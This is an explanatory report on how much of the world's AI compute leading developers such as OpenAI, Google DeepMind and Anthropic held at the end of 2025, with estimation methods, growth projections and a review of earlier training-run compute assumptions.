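Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together were probably using less than half.

Much of OpenAI's range comes from uncertainty about how many chips were running. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI's 1.7 million were 11% of them. If it takes two, 12 million were running and OpenAI's share was 14%.

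Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave separate estimates for the five developers that September:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million | 100-day run on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 5.2e27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 4.7e27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 3.6e27 |
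| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 3.0e27 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 1.8e27 |

Together they had 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the total. If only 12 million chips were in operation, the same estimates would add up to just over half of them, though a longer installation delay would also lower the figures for Google and Meta.

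OpenAI's row has the firmest basis because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from that capacity. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. Epoch assumes that OpenAI bought chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, which gives an average of about 1,090 watts per H100-equivalent. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the power-based estimate.

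The other rows rest on weaker evidence. Anthropic's comes from a memo to investors in which OpenAI, its competitor, estimated Anthropic's power capacity. It is hard to tell how much of Google's and Meta's hardware goes to their AI laboratories and how much to cloud customers or to choosing advertisements. Epoch AI calls its estimate of Meta's split "pretty rough" and thinks the laboratory's share could be anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

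Three of the five could have exceeded 3e27 FLOP in 100 days if they had put every chip they used into one run, and Meta's laboratory would have come very close. By that measure, a single developer had the equivalent of the world's entire 2023 output less than two years after the last of those chips shipped. OpenAI grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If its growth rate was steady, it passed a million around August 2025.

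### How long developers can outgrow the world

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. A developer can keep that up only by using a larger and larger share of the world's chips. To illustrate how long this could last, Epoch AI supposes that the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, as they would if theirs quadrupled each year and the world's tripled. After *t* years, their share is

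**20% × (4/3)^t**

The share doubles from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years, passes 80% in five, and would reach 100% after 5.6 years if nothing changed. At the same growth rates, the combined share of all five developers would rise from 38% to 100% in about 3.4 years, or by the spring of 2029.

No group of companies will get every chip, so growth would have to slow before then. The illustration also assumes that both growth rates stay constant, and two or three years of data are not enough to establish either rate.

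The first months of 2026 did fit the pattern. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from a competitor for up to $15 billion a year. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30%, as one would expect if large buyers were competing with others for chips.

Once the leading developers hold most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as chip output allows. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, even though each dollar buys about 30% more computing every year. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Even if spending stayed constant, developers would keep adding chips for years, and better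 methods would get more out of them.

### Experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users

Most of a developer's compute goes to work other than its largest training run, so total compute is a poor guide to the size of that run. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (which includes training) and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that most research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

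If both patterns held at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development, of which fewer than 440,000 were used for final runs. Those chips could do at most 1.3e27 FLOP in 100 days, less than half of the central case. The share used for final runs is an average, however, and a company can exceed it by suspending other work for a few months when a run is important enough.

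This supports the view that the single large training run is no longer the main use of AI compute, but it is weaker evidence that compute has moved away from such runs. OpenAI used a smaller share of its compute for research and development in 2025 than in 2024, so the share for serving users rose. But experiments already took most of the research compute in 2024, and in 2023 Altman wanted extra chips more for serving users than for training. No comparable breakdown exists for the period when OpenAI was training GPT-4.

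Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that user demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, despite large gains in that capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity to serve AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Serving capacity depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. The more users will pay for this capacity, the more revenue a developer gives up by reserving a million chips for one training run.

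Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what counts as one training run. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful answers more likely. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which many separate groups of chips can do at once. When xAI launched Grok 4, it presented a chart in which this stage used about as much compute as the earlier training on text. A developer could therefore use more than 3e27 FLOP in total without using that much in a single run of training on text. Comparisons with GPT-4 become less exact as the later stages grow, because the estimate of GPT-4's compute mostly covers training on text.

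### How the 2023 inputs held up

**Chip count.** The estimate of about a million Hopper chips has held up well, unlike the summer 2023 forecast of 550,000 H100s.

**Peak throughput.** The H100's specification was never in much doubt, but the choice of number format matters more now because, as Epoch AI understands it, major developers train with 8-bit numbers. A 16-bit ceiling is still a fair comparison for GPT-4 and Llama 3, but for a run in 2026 it may be too low by a factor of up to 1.6.

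The assumptions of 35% utilisation and a 100-day run remain reasonable guesses for a million chips, but neither has had a real test at that scale. The best public measurements still come from runs on tens of thousands of chips, and developers have not said how efficiently they use their new sites or how long their latest runs last.

The assumed share of chips available for one run overstated what developers would do more than any other input. The generous case gave one run every chip, and the narrower range gave one developer 10–40% of them. OpenAI ended 2023 with about 103,000 H100-equivalents, including older chips, which equaled only a tenth of the year's Hopper output. Meta bought more, but its late-2024 cluster of 100,000 H100s was roughly 15% of its AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The suggestion that a developer could use 80% of its chips for training also looks too high for OpenAI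 in 2025, when research and development together used about half.

The largest known runs have used a few per cent of the world's AI chips. GPT-4 used 1–4% of Nvidia's chips. Llama 3's 16,384 H100s were about 1% of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2023, and Colossus 1 had about 3% of those sold by the end of 2024. Runs grew mainly because developers used more chips as production increased. On the simplest argument from GPT-4's small share, developers would have used a much larger share of the stock.

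One year's chip output therefore never limited a known training run. When all of 2023's chips were ready, in early 2024, the largest run with disclosed compute was Llama 3, which used 1.3% of the ceiling. In August 2024, the biggest single data centre could have done only 8% of the ceiling in 100 days. By the time any site could complete the whole central-case run, chipmakers had sold more than 20 times as many chips as in 2023.

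The shortage was still real. A developer who wanted 50,000 H100s in 2023 and could get only 20,000 had to train a smaller model or wait, no matter how many chips existed worldwide. Higher output would have shortened that developer's wait. The world's total stock itself would start to limit training runs only if one developer controlled most of it and used most of that share to train a single model.
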